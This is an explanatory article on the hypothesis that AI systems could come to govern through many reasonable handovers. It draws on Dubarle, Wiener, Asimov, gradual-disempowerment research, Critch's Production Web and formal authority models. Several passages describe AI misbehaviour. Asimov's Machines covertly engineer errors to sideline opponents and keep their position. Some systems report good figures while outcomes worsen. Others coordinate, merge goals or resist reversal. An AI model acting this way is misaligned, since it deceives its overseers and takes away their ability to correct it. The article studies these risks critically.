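# How AI could come to govern through accumulated delegation

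## What it would mean for AI to rule without being appointed

AI rule by accumulated delegation is the hypothesis that governments and firms could hand so many tasks to artificial intelligence (AI) systems, one at a time and each for a good reason, that the systems end up governing in practice although nobody chose to put them in charge. A version of the idea appeared in a French newspaper in 1948, when hardly any computers existed. People who have taken it up since disagree about whether it could happen and whether it would be bad.

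Suppose a ministry that pays housing support has an AI system draft replies to applicants, which clerks correct and sign. The drafts are good and the backlog shrinks. Next the ministry lets the system rank open cases by urgency, because no clerk has time to look at them all. The clerks find that they nearly always agree with its recommendations on simple renewals, so the ministry lets it decide those alone and keeps the clerks for hard cases. A few years later the system holds the only complete record of which regulations lead to appeals, hardship and waste, so when the minister wants to amend the regulations, it makes sense to ask the system for a proposal. The proposal comes with reasons and cost estimates, officials find little to change, and the minister signs it.

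No step in this chain appoints the system as ruler. The statute names the minister throughout, and parliament can question the minister about any of it. Yet by the end the system sets the order of the work, decides most cases and writes the rules for deciding the rest. Moving from deciding cases to writing rules is also a smaller step than it looks. Schneier on Security's *AI Has a Democracy Problem*, a critique of treating government as an information system, notes that putting policy into practice at street level "creates, shapes and modifies policy as often as it executes it". If that is true of human officials, the ministry gave away some of its rule-making when it handed over the routine renewals, before anyone asked the system to draft a regulation.

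Delegation also changes the clerks. Sorota's *Rescuing Democracy From The Quiet Rule Of AI* describes how an algorithm's recommendation becomes "the default, then the rule", while the clerk who is supposed to check it seldom does. This is partly because the institution discourages departing from the recommendation, and partly because the clerk has forgotten how to check it.

### The terms and the thesis

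Delegation means that one party, the delegator, gives another, the delegate, the power to decide or act on its behalf, normally with the right to take it back. A delegate can be a person, a body such as a central bank, or an AI system. A mandate is the set of purposes and limits that a delegate has received, or that others hold it to. In the imagined ministry, every handover had a mandate of sorts: answer accurately, put urgent cases first, apply the renewal rules. Nobody wrote a mandate covering all the handovers together, because nobody had decided on them as a whole.

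Power *de jure* is power in law, and power *de facto* is power in fact. One party can hold legal power for a long time while another holds actual power. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) gives the old example of a clever Greek philosopher who was the slave of a duller Roman. The philosopher must often have dominated his master's actions rather than obeyed his wishes, even though Roman law clearly put the master in charge. Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), thought the example exposed a contradiction in what people want from an intelligent servant, since complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together.

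An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks and acts through software tools. While a drafting system writes a letter for a clerk to send, an agent can also send it, change the payment and book the next review. A superintelligence would be an AI system far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work. The hypothesis does not require a superintelligence or a system that wants power, so the ministry's system could be mediocre at everything except housing files.

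In full, the thesis has four steps:

1. Each handover is reasonable at the time. The system does the task faster, more cheaply or better than the people who did it before.
2. Handovers accumulate. Different officials make them in different years, and it is nobody's job to add them up.
3. Taking them back becomes impractical, although the legal right to do so stays intact. The people who knew how to do the work have left, and other offices have come to depend on the system's speed.
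4. Final decisions then rest with the systems, whatever the law says about who makes them.

Few people would dispute the first two steps as a description of how organisations adopt useful tools. The argument depends mainly on the third and fourth. "Impractical" can mean anything from an expensive year of retraining, which governments tolerate fairly often, to a collapse of payments that no minister would survive. The fourth step requires more than heavy reliance, because a minister who depends on the system for every draft still has the final decision if they can reject a draft and enforce that rejection. What it takes to hold sovereignty, or final power in a political community, is a separate question.

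In the thesis, AI comes to govern through accumulated delegation, without a moment at which a person or machine seizes power against the will of those who held it. This also differs from a treaty creating an AI ruler, which would be an open decision, because it leaves no text that people could debate beforehand and invoke afterwards.

### Dubarle, Wiener and Asimov

On 28 December 1948, the newspaper *Le Monde* published a review of Wiener's *Cybernetics* by Dominique Dubarle, a Dominican friar and theologian. Triclot (2010), in *La machine à gouverner*, notes how early this was. The book had been out for about two months, and almost no machine in the world, and certainly none in France, deserved to be called a computer. Dubarle reasoned from devices that existed or seemed within reach. An anti-aircraft predictor estimates where a pilot who knows he is under fire will probably be in a few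 seconds. A chess machine picks a good move against an opponent. Dubarle reasoned that a machine with both abilities, supplied with data on production, markets and opinion, would be a *machine à gouverner*, or governing machine, which would forecast how a society will develop and find the most favourable decision.

The political part of his argument rests on game theory, John von Neumann's mathematics of choices whose outcomes depend on what others choose. With such a machine, the State would become the best-informed player in every game and the sole coordinator of everyone's partial decisions. Everyone else would have to choose between near-immediate ruin and cooperation with the plan. The State could bring this about without violence, just by playing the game well.

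Dubarle did not think the machine was close, because people change the rules of the human game as they react to its results. His example was the Gallup poll's failure in that year's American presidential election. As far as he could judge, prediction would be stable under only two conditions. Either the mass of players stays unaware enough for skilled players to exploit them, or the players have enough goodwill to refer their decisions to one or a few privileged leaders of the game. The second condition is delegation, and his verb for it in the French original, which Pièces et main d'œuvre's *Règne machinal* (2021) reprints, is *s'en remettre à*, to leave a matter in someone's hands. He expected no good of either condition, and foresaw a "political Leviathan" and a world in which the statistical happiness of the masses might depend on deliberate injustice.

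Wiener, in *The Human Use of Human Beings*, quoted the article at length but thought the governing machine was far too crude to control humanity by itself. He feared instead that a person or a bloc would use such machines to increase their control over everyone else, or that leaders would govern by techniques so narrow and indifferent to human possibility that a machine might as well have conceived them. He argued that bureaus, armies and corporations are machines of flesh and blood, and that entrusting decisions to them carries the same risk as entrusting decisions to computers. He added that a machine that learns will not necessarily decide as its owners would have.

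By 1960 Wiener was less reassured. After 10 to 20 hours of training, the checkers programs of the day could beat the person who had programmed them. Wiener argued that people may eventually be able to understand any machine, but if they understand it only after it has finished its task, their criticism comes too late to matter. He gave the example of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsaleable stock before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The owner could have switched the factory off at any time in those months, but he didn't know that he should. This gives the third step a basis that depends on neither law nor hostile machines, since a delegator can keep every formal power to intervene and still not know when to use it. Wiener identified this mechanism from checkers and a hypothetical factory, and did not observe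 it in any government.

Isaac Asimov's short story "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), in *I, Robot*, comes closest to the thesis as it now stands. It is set in 2052, when four Machines, one for each region of a united Earth, calculate what the world's farms, mines and factories should produce. Human officials remain in every post, but one of the four regional Vice-Co-ordinators admits that his job is largely "a sinecure" and that the Machine does all the work. Factory ownership no longer matters, because owners can only sensibly use their factories as the Machines direct, and they follow the advice because it is good. The director of research says that no human could check the Machines, because engineers produced each one through ten rounds of using one artificial brain to calculate a more complicated one.

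The plot concerns small errors, such as a canal running two months late and the production of too much steel. The World Co-ordinator, Stephen Byerley, suspects that members of an anti-Machine society are ignoring instructions. The robot psychologist Susan Calvin persuades him that disobedience is useless, because the Machines treat an executive's departure from their advice as data and adjust their next advice just enough to cancel it out. She infers that the Machines make the errors deliberately, to ease their opponents out of positions of influence while harming them as little as possible. Byerley finds this horrible, but Calvin suggests it may be wonderful.

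The story helps show which parts of the idea can be separated, though fiction is no evidence that any of this would happen. The first two steps take place before the story opens. It portrays the third very well, including officials who no longer find their position odd. It reaches the fourth through two devices that the ministry lacks. One is the First Law of Robotics, a built-in rule that forbids robots to harm people or to let them come to harm through inaction. Calvin stretches this law to cover humanity as a whole, and it guarantees that the Machines mean well. The other is a covert campaign by the Machines to protect their own position. The thesis cannot rely on such a guarantee, and it is meant to hold even without a covert campaign.

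### Welcome, fear and doubt

The strongest case for welcoming AI rule also comes from Asimov. In "Evidence", the story just before, Calvin says that a robot would make the best possible civil executive, being incapable "of tyranny, of corruption, of stupidity, of prejudice". Her robot would also step down after a decent term. That matters because the third step of the thesis removes this exit, and the Machines of the later story never leave. Outside fiction, the case is more modest. Sorota, who opposes AI rule, grants that AI can make some decisions more efficient and less biased, and might save lives. Someone who has waited a year for a decision from a prejudiced office that lost their file has good reason to prefer a machine.

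Those who fear the outcome have two different complaints, and evidence on one does little to settle the other. The first is that the results would turn bad for people. This is the core of the argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) about the economy, culture and the state. The second applies even if the results are excellent and the decisions are fully transparent. Sorota argues that "a decision explained is still a decision imposed", and that people want recognition as well as good administration.

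Doubters dispute different steps. An official in Asimov's story doubts the third. He says the Machine is a labour-saving device and his region could manage without it, though more slowly. Lucien Kalfon, a graduate of France's school for senior civil servants, doubted the fourth in a 1980 *Le Monde* article that Pièces et main d'œuvre also reprint. He wrote that computers only answer questions, and that people always conceive and ask them. His claim holds for the ministry while its system drafts letters and ranks cases, but much less well once the minister asks it, "what should the regulations be?"

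Wiener's early objection is harder to answer. If a supplier or a few officials can change the system's aims, then they rule, and calling it AI rule helps hide that. Accumulated delegation would still have moved power away from the minister and the voters, but to other people. Anyone citing a real case in favour of the fourth step first has to establish who can change the system's aims.

This kind of rule may also not be new. When Byerley protests that mankind has lost its say in its own future, Calvin answers that it never had any, having always been at the mercy of economic forces, climate and war. Sorota makes the milder claim that citizens have been handing judgment to experts and agencies piece by piece for decades, and that AI completes the habit. If so, the ministry's clerks were already deferring to something before the system arrived, and a fair test would compare AI rule with that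 earlier deference, not with an ideal of self-government.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

Theoretical argument can show that the four steps fit together and expose hidden premises, but it can't establish how often those premises hold. Formal models have the same limit but are more rigorous. Given stated assumptions about what each party knows and wants, they can prove that control may shift while the law stays fixed. Political philosophy has to come in early, because two people who disagree about what makes someone a ruler will reach opposite conclusions about the same ministry, and more data won't resolve their disagreement.

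Some delegates in history came to rule in their masters' names. Their cases can show that the path exists and roughly how long it took, but they were people with ambitions and heirs, and an AI system may have neither. Legal analysis can establish whether long practice becomes a binding rule and what duties a body has if it holds power without being appointed. It is a poor guide to who actually decides, because the thesis is that AI could rule while the legal record looked normal.

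Experiments come closest to showing cause. A researcher can give people AI advice, plant mistakes in it and count how many they catch. But such studies usually last hours, whereas the clerks in the ministry lose their skill over years. Deployed systems can be studied for years, but with weak controls, and the best-known cases tend to be ones that a government advertised or that ended in scandal. Ideally, measurement would connect these two kinds of evidence. The obvious number to track is the override rate, the share of a system's recommendations that a human reverses, but it would be near zero both if the system were nearly always right and if the clerks had stopped reading the files.

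## The argument that many reasonable handovers add up to rule

Nobody in the imagined ministry wanted to lose control, and any of the clerks could have objected. Anyone who argues that the same drift could spread through a whole society therefore has to explain why votes, strikes, courts and rival institutions wouldn't stop it. Kulveit and colleagues try to explain this in six claims. They call the outcome gradual disempowerment, in which people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state in small steps, without an AI revolt.

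### Why institutions have served people

Kulveit and colleagues start from the claim that large social systems serve people fairly well today, though nothing guarantees this. They argue that people influence these systems both deliberately, when they vote, strike or boycott a company, and by being necessary, since economies and states run on human labour and thought. They think necessity probably matters more, and that people overlook it because nobody has ever seen an economy or a state that didn't need them.

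The paper uses the example of a cup of coffee. Someone in a rich country can reliably buy one because farmers, shippers and baristas all work for their own reasons, and because the buyer earns money by doing something useful for somebody else. In the United States, consumer spending makes up around 70% of gross domestic product, and labour's share of it has stayed near 60% for over a century. People both work in the economy and buy from it, so it mostly produces what they want.

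States have needed people too, to staff offices, pay taxes and fight. Drawing on the sociologist Charles Tilly, Kulveit and colleagues argue that this need made states more responsive to their people. Governments paid for schools because they wanted an educated workforce, and had reason to extend political rights if they wanted a motivated army. Even a dictator needs police and soldiers, who can refuse orders, and has to worry about an uprising.

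The third claim is that both kinds of influence weaken once AI does the work. A strike achieves little if the employer can replace the strikers with AI. A government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to invest in its citizens. If it automates its police and army, it no longer depends on people who might refuse orders, and it may be able to predict and break up protests before they grow. Elections could continue, and politicians would still officially decide, but they would ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to word them and what the existing law is. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment and accept that it might bring less crime, less petty corruption and better services. They call the worse case, in which people struggle to secure basic needs or freedoms, absolute disempowerment.

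The best evidence they offer for this claim is the rentier state, which is funded by oil or similar income and taxes its people little. Citizens of such states tend to take less part in politics, and the government can buy the loyalty of elites and the army. Norway is one exception. It was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that established institutions can survive a change in the source of government income. But Norway still taxes its workers and needs them. No existing state has a government that needs almost nobody, so this link in the argument rests on extrapolation.

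### Why one institution might not rescue another

Kulveit and colleagues also argue that where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did. They add that the economy, culture and the state affect one another, so a failure in one can spread to the others. If all three drift away from human interests, people end up unable to command resources or influence events, which Kulveit and colleagues regard as an existential catastrophe, possibly including extinction.

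Culture is the least obvious of the three. Kulveit and colleagues treat ideas and customs as variants that compete to spread. Harmful ideologies have always needed human followers, so one that ruined its community tended to disappear with it. That limit would weaken if AI systems produced and passed on much of the culture. The paper gives a small example from 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed a volatile personality that called itself Sydney. Users posted the conversations, the posts entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of text can now bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies.

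Harm in one of these systems can spread to the others, though one would normally expect them to correct each other, with governments regulating markets and public opinion restraining governments. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades using their profits to shape both policy and attitudes to smoking, and companies that profit from AI have similar reasons to oppose limits on it.

Fixing the problem in one part of society can also move it to another. Suppose AI takes most jobs and the state taxes AI profits to pay everyone an income. People have money again, but they have lost their leverage as taxpayers, and the government has gained leverage over them. If the state then protects people from AI propaganda, it gains power over what they read and hear just as it needs them less. No institution seems likely to stay unaffected and help, because the incentives to use AI are so widespread.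 Companies want cheaper work, armies want to keep up with their rivals, and lonely people want patient company.

This shows that checks between institutions can fail together, but not that they will. The tobacco campaign lasted for decades, yet many governments eventually taxed and restricted smoking. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that those governments still needed healthy workers. That answer depends on the earlier claim that governments respond to their citizens because they need them.

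### How refusing becomes harder

The four-step thesis also needs a reason why people would keep handing over tasks after they began to worry. The most developed one is competition, which the AI researcher Andrew Critch illustrated with his Production Web story in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021).

The story begins when technology companies sell "management assistant" software, which studies a firm's cash flows and communications and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers discover that the software can direct their staff without them, and firms that don't use it start to fall behind. The most automated firms close deals fastest, so they increasingly trade with each other. Firms in materials, property, construction, utilities and robotic manufacturing eventually form a self-sufficient network. One of them builds an engineering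 version of the software, which can upgrade the management version. Within a few years, most human workers have left with very generous retirement packages.

People outside the web get cheap goods but lose sight of how the web works. Human-run banks are too slow for it, so the firms switch to digital currencies, and auditors lose the paper trail. Courts can't easily find harm, because competition law is based on consumer welfare and consumers are doing well. Even the firms' own boards can't tell whether the companies serve people or merely appease them. By the time everyone agrees that the firms' objectives are incompatible with human survival, people depend on the firms for basic needs and can't stop them. The firms go on using up land, water and eventually oxygen.

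Critch told the story again with engineers automated before managers, and a third time with banks that automate themselves to keep up. In the bank version, countries with strict regulation lose business to countries with loose regulation, and either relax their rules or cease to matter. All three versions end the same way. Critch calls what they describe a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning it tends to run to completion no matter who carries out each step. His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant, which gets there even if one person wanders off or a different person leads.

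Three versions of a story show that several routes are imaginable, but not that competition in a real economy is strong enough to produce the ending. An automated firm could work at full speed and still pay its shareholders, who would spend the money on food and clean water. For the story to work, the owners have to lose control of the proceeds as well as the work. Part of that loss comes from the premise that the software's real objectives are opaque settings left over from its early training. But a board could give up some control even if the software were perfectly loyal. If regular meetings with the board slow a company down, the board might tell the system to stop asking, while wishing that every other board would keep theirs asking.

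In *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper on AI and national security, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) extend the argument to states. They argue that a military without AI would be outmatched, so governments would have little choice but to rely on automated defence. This is plausible for armies, but it applies poorly to a housing ministry, which has no competitor and can't go bankrupt. A minister who keeps human clerks faces complaints about waiting times and demands for savings from the finance ministry, but governments resist such pressures for decades when they want to. The claim that competition would force civil administrators to delegate to AI is mostly an assumption.

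Loss of skill is a second reason. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, traces it to short-sighted policy. AI systems that select news to attract attention make conspicuous crises seem more urgent than slow structural problems. Governments hurry to respond, and human deliberation starts to look too slow, so they delegate more to AI. Forecasters and analysts move to emergency work or leave. After this has happened enough times, nobody in government has the skill to challenge the AI's recommendations, although people still vote and parliaments still pass budgets.

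The argument is coherent, but its numbers add little support. Sahoo estimates that capacity would pass the point of no return in 15 to 20 years, but the model assumes the decline, because it lets capacity shrink and never grow. Sahoo also takes one rate of skill loss from a paper called "No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory", and puts $150 billion at about 86% of US federal spending in 2007, when the government spent well over $2 trillion. Experiments would be needed to show whether people who review AI decisions do lose skill. Kulveit and colleagues add, more simply, that people may stop training for a job as soon as they expect a machine to do it. A ministry could then run short of competent clerks before its AI system was good enough to replace them.

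AI can also keep officials from seeing the facts. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in *What failure looks like* (2019) that machine learning will make people much better at getting what they can measure, and that this could cause a slow catastrophe. A system trained on measurable results may produce good figures while the thing people care about gets worse. In the comments on the post, he imagined judging AI systems by videos of their work. The videos could still look fine after things had gone badly wrong, because the facts that would reveal the problem would be too complicated for people to understand. The ministry has a modest version of this problem if the system that decides cases also writes the monthly report on its own performance. An independent audit would help, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that reviewers may need yet more AI to understand what they are auditing.

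All this leaves people dependent on the systems. Hendrycks and his co-authors use the term "irreversible entanglement" for the point at which essential infrastructure and markets can't be separated from AI without risking collapse. They compare it to the power grid, which nobody can shut off without immense cost, and add that people would also have lost the skills to take over. The comparison shows why switching everything off would be unthinkable, but not that people would be unable to change how the systems work. Governments regulate, rebuild and sometimes nationalise power grids without turning them off. For people to be unable to change the systems, something would have to resist the change. Christiano described such resistance in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), saying that nearly all the "people" doing anything in the world would by then oppose a reversal. He put the word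 in quotation marks because most of them would be AI systems. But this assumes that the systems have preferences about staying in charge, which the four-step thesis was supposed to avoid assuming.

### Four objections

People could lose control of AI systems even if shareholders still owned every automated company, citizens still elected every government, and the systems were legally bound to obey an order to slow down. The better argument for this is that owners can't supervise work that is too fast, large and complex for them to follow. Like the owner of Wiener's bottle factory, they wouldn't know when to step in. Kulveit and colleagues cite a weaker argument from the researcher Beren Millidge, who says that owning capital isn't enough to keep power when technology changes quickly. His example is England's landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution in a strong position and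 lost power to entrepreneurs. But the aristocrats owned the old source of wealth, whereas today's shareholders could own the new one, and the entrepreneurs had ambitions of their own, which AI systems might not.

Legal control also depends on who enforces the law. Carl Shulman, commenting on Christiano's post, complained that readers were picturing a future in which people merely became irrelevant. He wanted the post to say plainly that AI would control military force by the end. Christiano agreed that he had understated this, and stood by his line that military leaders might issue an order and find that nothing happens. If Shulman is right, owners and voters keep real control as long as people staff the police and army, however many ministries have automated. Automating the police and army would then be a much more important handover than automating housing support.

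Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, raised a different doubt in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". They argue that AI methods advance much faster than organisations adopt them, because organisations have to redesign how they work and move especially slowly where mistakes are dangerous. Factories took decades to reorganise around electric motors, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to take decades too. They expect people to remain in control, with much of their work being to supervise AI.

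The thesis is about gradual change, so slowness alone doesn't refute it. A slow handover gives a ministry more time to notice what is happening, but experienced clerks also have time to retire. The objection is stronger against the premise about competition. If hospitals and ministries can hold back for twenty years and survive, then refusing to delegate isn't ruinous and the handovers are more of a choice. Christiano expected much faster change. He thought the period in which people could no longer steer society might look brief to an onlooker, perhaps a year or two, because AI progress would be so rapid by then. The two sides disagree about how fast institutions adopt AI when nobody forces them to, which theory can't settle.

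Some critics say that the economy and the state never served people well, so there is little to lose. Kulveit and colleagues concede much of this, noting that markets have supported trades that people now find repugnant, and that states have taken property, revoked rights and organised genocide. They reply that these systems still needed people, which limited how badly and for how long the systems could mistreat them. The limit was evidently very low, because slave economies depended entirely on human labour and lasted for centuries. People can also be treated well when their work isn't needed. Many democracies spend heavily on pensioners, though pensioners vote and most workers hope to become pensioners one day. Need alone therefore doesn't determine how well institutions treat people, but a government that needed no one's work, taxes or obedience would have one less reason to treat people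 well.

The last objection is that many competing AI systems don't make a ruler. A ministry that dislikes one supplier's system can buy another, and systems built by rivals might expose each other's mistakes. One answer is the Production Web, in which people lose control even though no system is in charge. Another is that the systems may be less separate than they look. Gradient Institute's *scaling sameness* warns that when AI agents are alike, one unusual case can make them all fail at once. An operator then sees several agents agreeing with high confidence, as though they had checked each other's work. A third answer, from the commenter Wei Dai, is that AI systems could coordinate far more easily than people, even by merging their goals. Countries that allowed such mergers would gain an advantage over those that didn't, and some might end up with one AI running the whole economy.

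These answers support different conclusions. If the systems merge, there is a single ruler. If they are alike but separate, ministries may think they have a choice of advisers when they don't. In the Production Web, people stop ruling and nothing takes their place, which is disempowerment without AI rule. Shulman could also imagine a lasting patchwork in which AI systems have taken over some states while people still run others that are just as automated. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people would lose influence, but someone could accept all six of their claims and still deny that AI would govern.

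### If the systems are superintelligent and mean well

Much of this argument assumes AI systems that are flawed, or at least indifferent to people. Christiano's post is about what happens if developers fail at intent alignment, which means building AI that tries to do what its operators want. He thought they were more likely than not to succeed well enough to avoid catastrophe. Shulman thought people would immediately use even fairly well-aligned AI to build better-aligned AI and to undo damage such as Facebook's manipulation of users for clicks. He expected the future to go to one extreme or the other, without a long decline in between.

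Kulveit and colleagues disagree, because they think society can drift even while every system follows its instructions exactly. For example, an aligned system asked to shorten the housing queue would do so. It might also warn the minister that the clerks are losing their skills, but the minister might carry on anyway, since applicants are waiting and the system has been reliable so far.

Each handover is therefore more reasonable when the AI is both well-meaning and superintelligent. A mediocre system makes visible mistakes, which give people reasons to hesitate before delegating, and every scandal is a chance to take some power back. A well-meaning superintelligence would give them few such reasons or chances. At each step the minister would compare the likely results of delegating with those of keeping the decision, and conclude that delegating was better. The objection that people should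 govern themselves would still stand, even though the objection that AI rule turns out badly for them would lose most of its force.

Good results today may not last. Sahoo argues that systems built around the values of 2026 could be working against what people want by 2050, and that by then nobody might be able to correct them. A well-intentioned system might avoid this by keeping up with people's views, or by handing power back when they asked, as Asimov's robot politician did when its term ended. But people could then take decisions back only because the system allowed it.

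A delegator who wants more than that has to refuse some handovers that would improve results. Sahoo proposes reserving certain major decisions for people even if they decide worse, arguing that a society that never practises deliberation forgets how to do it. The minister would have to defend a longer queue or a worse regulation now to preserve an ability the ministry might not need for years, and do so again each time the system improved.

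## Models of authority that shifts while the law stays the same

A minister can keep every legal power and still lose control of the ministry to whoever knows more about its work. The German sociologist Max Weber gave the classic description in *Bureaucracy*, a chapter of *Economy and Society* (English translation 1968). He wrote that a political master always meets trained officials as a "dilettante facing the expert", whether that master is a parliament, a president, an absolute monarch or a people with the right to dismiss them. When Frederick the Great of Prussia issued angry decrees to abolish serfdom, his officials ignored them as the passing ideas of an amateur.

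Officials add to this advantage by keeping secrets. Weber thought any bureaucracy prefers a poorly informed parliament and resists its investigations. He also thought an absolute monarch could be weaker than a constitutional king, because the king hears public criticism of his officials while the absolute monarch learns only what his own officials tell him. The minister in the housing example ends up in the absolute monarch's position, because the AI system holds the only complete record of what the regulations do.

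Weber denied that being indispensable is enough to give anyone power. He believed that stopping an established bureaucracy would cause chaos, but he pointed out that slaves were just as indispensable to slave economies and did not rule them. He also noted that a bureaucracy will work for anyone who controls it, so an occupying army only has to replace the top officials. If he was right, showing that a ministry can't manage without its AI system doesn't show that the system governs. Showing that it governs requires explaining how better information turns into control over decisions.

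### How much a minister checks

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority in companies, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In its model, a delegator and a delegate can carry out one of several projects that look the same until someone investigates. Each party would find at least one project very bad, so a party that has learned nothing would rather do nothing than pick at random.

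The delegator has probability *E* of learning what every project is worth, and the delegate has probability *e*. An informed delegator chooses their own favourite, whatever the delegate recommends. An uninformed delegator accepts an informed delegate's recommendation, because there is a probability *a* that both prefer the same project. The delegate therefore effectively decides with probability (1 − *E*) × *e*, although the delegator could overrule any recommendation.

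The delegator also chooses how much to investigate. Suppose that the minister's preferred project is worth 1, that the system's is worth 0 when the two differ, and that being informed with probability *E* costs the minister *E*²/2 in effort. The minister's expected payoff is then:

*E* + (1 − *E*) × *a* × *e* − *E*²/2

The first term covers cases where the minister knows the best option, and the second covers cases where the minister relies on the system and their interests agree. At the margin, investigating more raises the minister's payoff by 1 − *ae*, because relying on the system would have been worth *ae* anyway, while the extra effort reduces it by *E*. The minister stops investigating when the gain and loss are equal, at *E* = 1 − *ae*.

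The table works this out for three systems. The numbers are only illustrative, and each system's *e* is held fixed.

| System | *a* | *e* | Minister is informed (*E*) | System decides | System prevails against the minister's interests | Minister's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak, mostly aligned | 0.9 | 0.5 | 55% | 23% | 2% | 0.60 |
| Strong, mostly aligned | 0.9 | 0.95 | 14.5% | 81% | 8% | 0.87 |
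| Strong, half aligned | 0.5 | 0.95 | 52.5% | 45% | 23% | 0.61 |

When the mostly aligned system improves, the share of cases it decides rises from about 23% to 81%. The law hasn't changed, and nobody has tricked or pressured the minister, who is considerably better off. The equally capable but half-aligned system decides only about 45%, because the minister has more reason to check it. With perfect alignment and perfect information, the minister would check nothing, decide nothing and get the highest possible payoff.

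Better alignment still helps the minister, because the mostly aligned system prevails against the minister's interests in 8% of cases, compared with 23% for the half-aligned one. The danger is that alignment could worsen after the minister has started checking less. If *a* fell from 0.9 to 0.5 while the minister kept investigating at the old rate of 14.5%, the system would prevail against the minister's interests in about 41% of cases.

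The override rate would falsely reassure the minister here. In the model, the minister reverses a recommendation with probability *E* × (1 − *a*), which falls from 5.5% to about 1.5% as the mostly aligned system improves, even though the system's aims are no closer to the minister's. A minister who was always informed would reverse 10% of its recommendations.

In Aghion and Tirole's full model, the delegate also chooses how hard to work, and works less when the delegator is likely to interfere. When their interests are closer, the delegator checks less, so the delegate works harder and learns more, which gives the delegator even less reason to check. The prospect of being overruled presumably doesn't reduce software's effort, so a fixed *e* probably suits AI better than it suits a human official.

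In Aghion and Tirole's model, a superior gives a subordinate formal authority mainly to encourage initiative and to make the job attractive enough to accept. A minister doesn't need to do either for software. This suggests that governments would have little reason to give AI systems formal authority by statute, even while those systems were taking over most of the decisions.

### More systems, less time and costlier reversals

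Authority can shift even if the delegate doesn't improve. Aghion and Tirole also consider a delegator who supervises several subordinates with limited attention. Suppose the minister has ten systems, all as weak as the one in the table's first row. With the same cost formula applied to total effort, the minister is informed about each system's cases only 5.5% of the time. Each system then decides about 47% of its own cases, twice as many as before. This is the part of the model closest to accumulated delegation, since each new handover leaves less attention for the earlier ones. Losing experienced staff could also shift authority, because making investigation ten times as costly would have the same effect on *E*.

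Urgency also weakens checking. If a decision will soon lose its value, the delegator investigates briefly or not at all, and may approve a trusted delegate's proposal without checking it. Shared supervision can also weaken checking, because when several owners divide the benefits, each may leave the work to the others. With enough owners, the extra checkers can sometimes make up for this.

Many governments would rather let a system act first and intervene if something goes wrong. Aghion and Tirole call this contingent delegation and compare it to impeaching a president. The delegator can stop a project that is already running, but stopping it is disruptive, so it makes sense only when it prevents a large loss. Suppose stopping the housing system would delay everyone's payments by a month. A minister might accept that to prevent a disaster, but not to correct a regulation that is merely worse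 than it should be. If stopping the system did more harm than the minister could ever expect to prevent, the minister would never use the right to intervene, even though it remained in the statute.

The model also gives a reason for the secrecy that Weber described. A subordinate gains from helping the delegator investigate only if the chance that the delegator's choice suits the subordinate is greater than *e*. If both chances of agreement are 0.9, a subordinate with *e* at 0.5 does better by sharing information, while one with *e* at 0.95 does better by withholding it. This reasoning applies to an AI system only if the system, or the company that supplies it, gains from getting its own way.

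Formal authority can still be useful to someone who can't judge a recommendation. Aghion and Tirole point out that an uninformed delegator can refuse to approve anything until the delegate has ruled out the harmful options, provided the delegator can verify the evidence. A minister who doesn't understand a proposed regulation could demand proof that it won't leave eligible families without support.

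The shift in authority is also reversible in the basic model. If the strong system became weak again, the minister would go back to being informed 55% of the time. The model therefore explains how real authority could move to a system, but not why it would stay there. For authority to stay, checking or reversing decisions would have to become harder as the ministry relied on the system, which Aghion and Tirole don't model.

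### Counting the people who can settle a choice

Groups make many public decisions, so a model of one minister and one system is too simple. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026), a report from the American research institute RAND, uses social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups reach decisions. It examines decisive coalitions, groups whose agreement is enough to settle a choice. A decisive coalition is minimal if it would no longer be decisive without any one of its members. The report's three metrics are the distribution of decisive coalitions, the size of the minimal ones and who belongs to them.

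A committee of five that decides by majority illustrates what these metrics can detect, though the example is not a RAND result. Any three members can decide a vote, so there are ten minimal winning coalitions, all of them entirely human at first. If AI takes one seat, four all-human trios remain. If it takes a second, only one remains, although people still hold a majority. If it takes a third, none remain, and the AI members can win without any human vote. There are ten winning trios throughout, so someone who looked only at the voting rules would see no difference.

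Moon and Boudreaux identify three ways AI can reduce people's influence. In AI enfranchisement, AI systems gain decision-making power, as in the committee above. In human disenfranchisement, fewer people take part in decisions. If the committee abolished two seats instead of filling them with AI, every coalition would be human but smaller, since any two of the remaining three people could settle a choice.

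AI agenda control means that AI systems shape which options reach the people who decide. Suppose an AI system drafts three regulations for an all-human committee of five and leaves out a fourth that most members would have preferred. All ten possible three-member majorities are still human, but none of them can choose the missing regulation. In the interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (RAND, 2026), Boudreaux called agenda control the most subtle of the three, because people wouldn't know about options they hadn't seen. Measuring it would require working out what the committee could have considered, which may be nearly as hard as drafting the regulations without the system.

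In the model's terminal state, a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. If those choices include the voting rules and the membership, nobody outside the coalition can vote to change the arrangement. A lone human dictator would also meet this definition, so whether the terminal state amounts to AI rule also depends on who is in the coalition.

People could also lose control well before the terminal state. A committee of five AI members, with no human votes, still has ten minimal coalitions, so it wouldn't count as terminal. Boudreaux argues that the end state would be hard to reverse for reasons such as lost skills and the cost of removing the systems. These are plausible claims about institutions, but counting coalitions can't establish them. The count can help show where power lies, and Moon and Boudreaux recommend tracking it over time.

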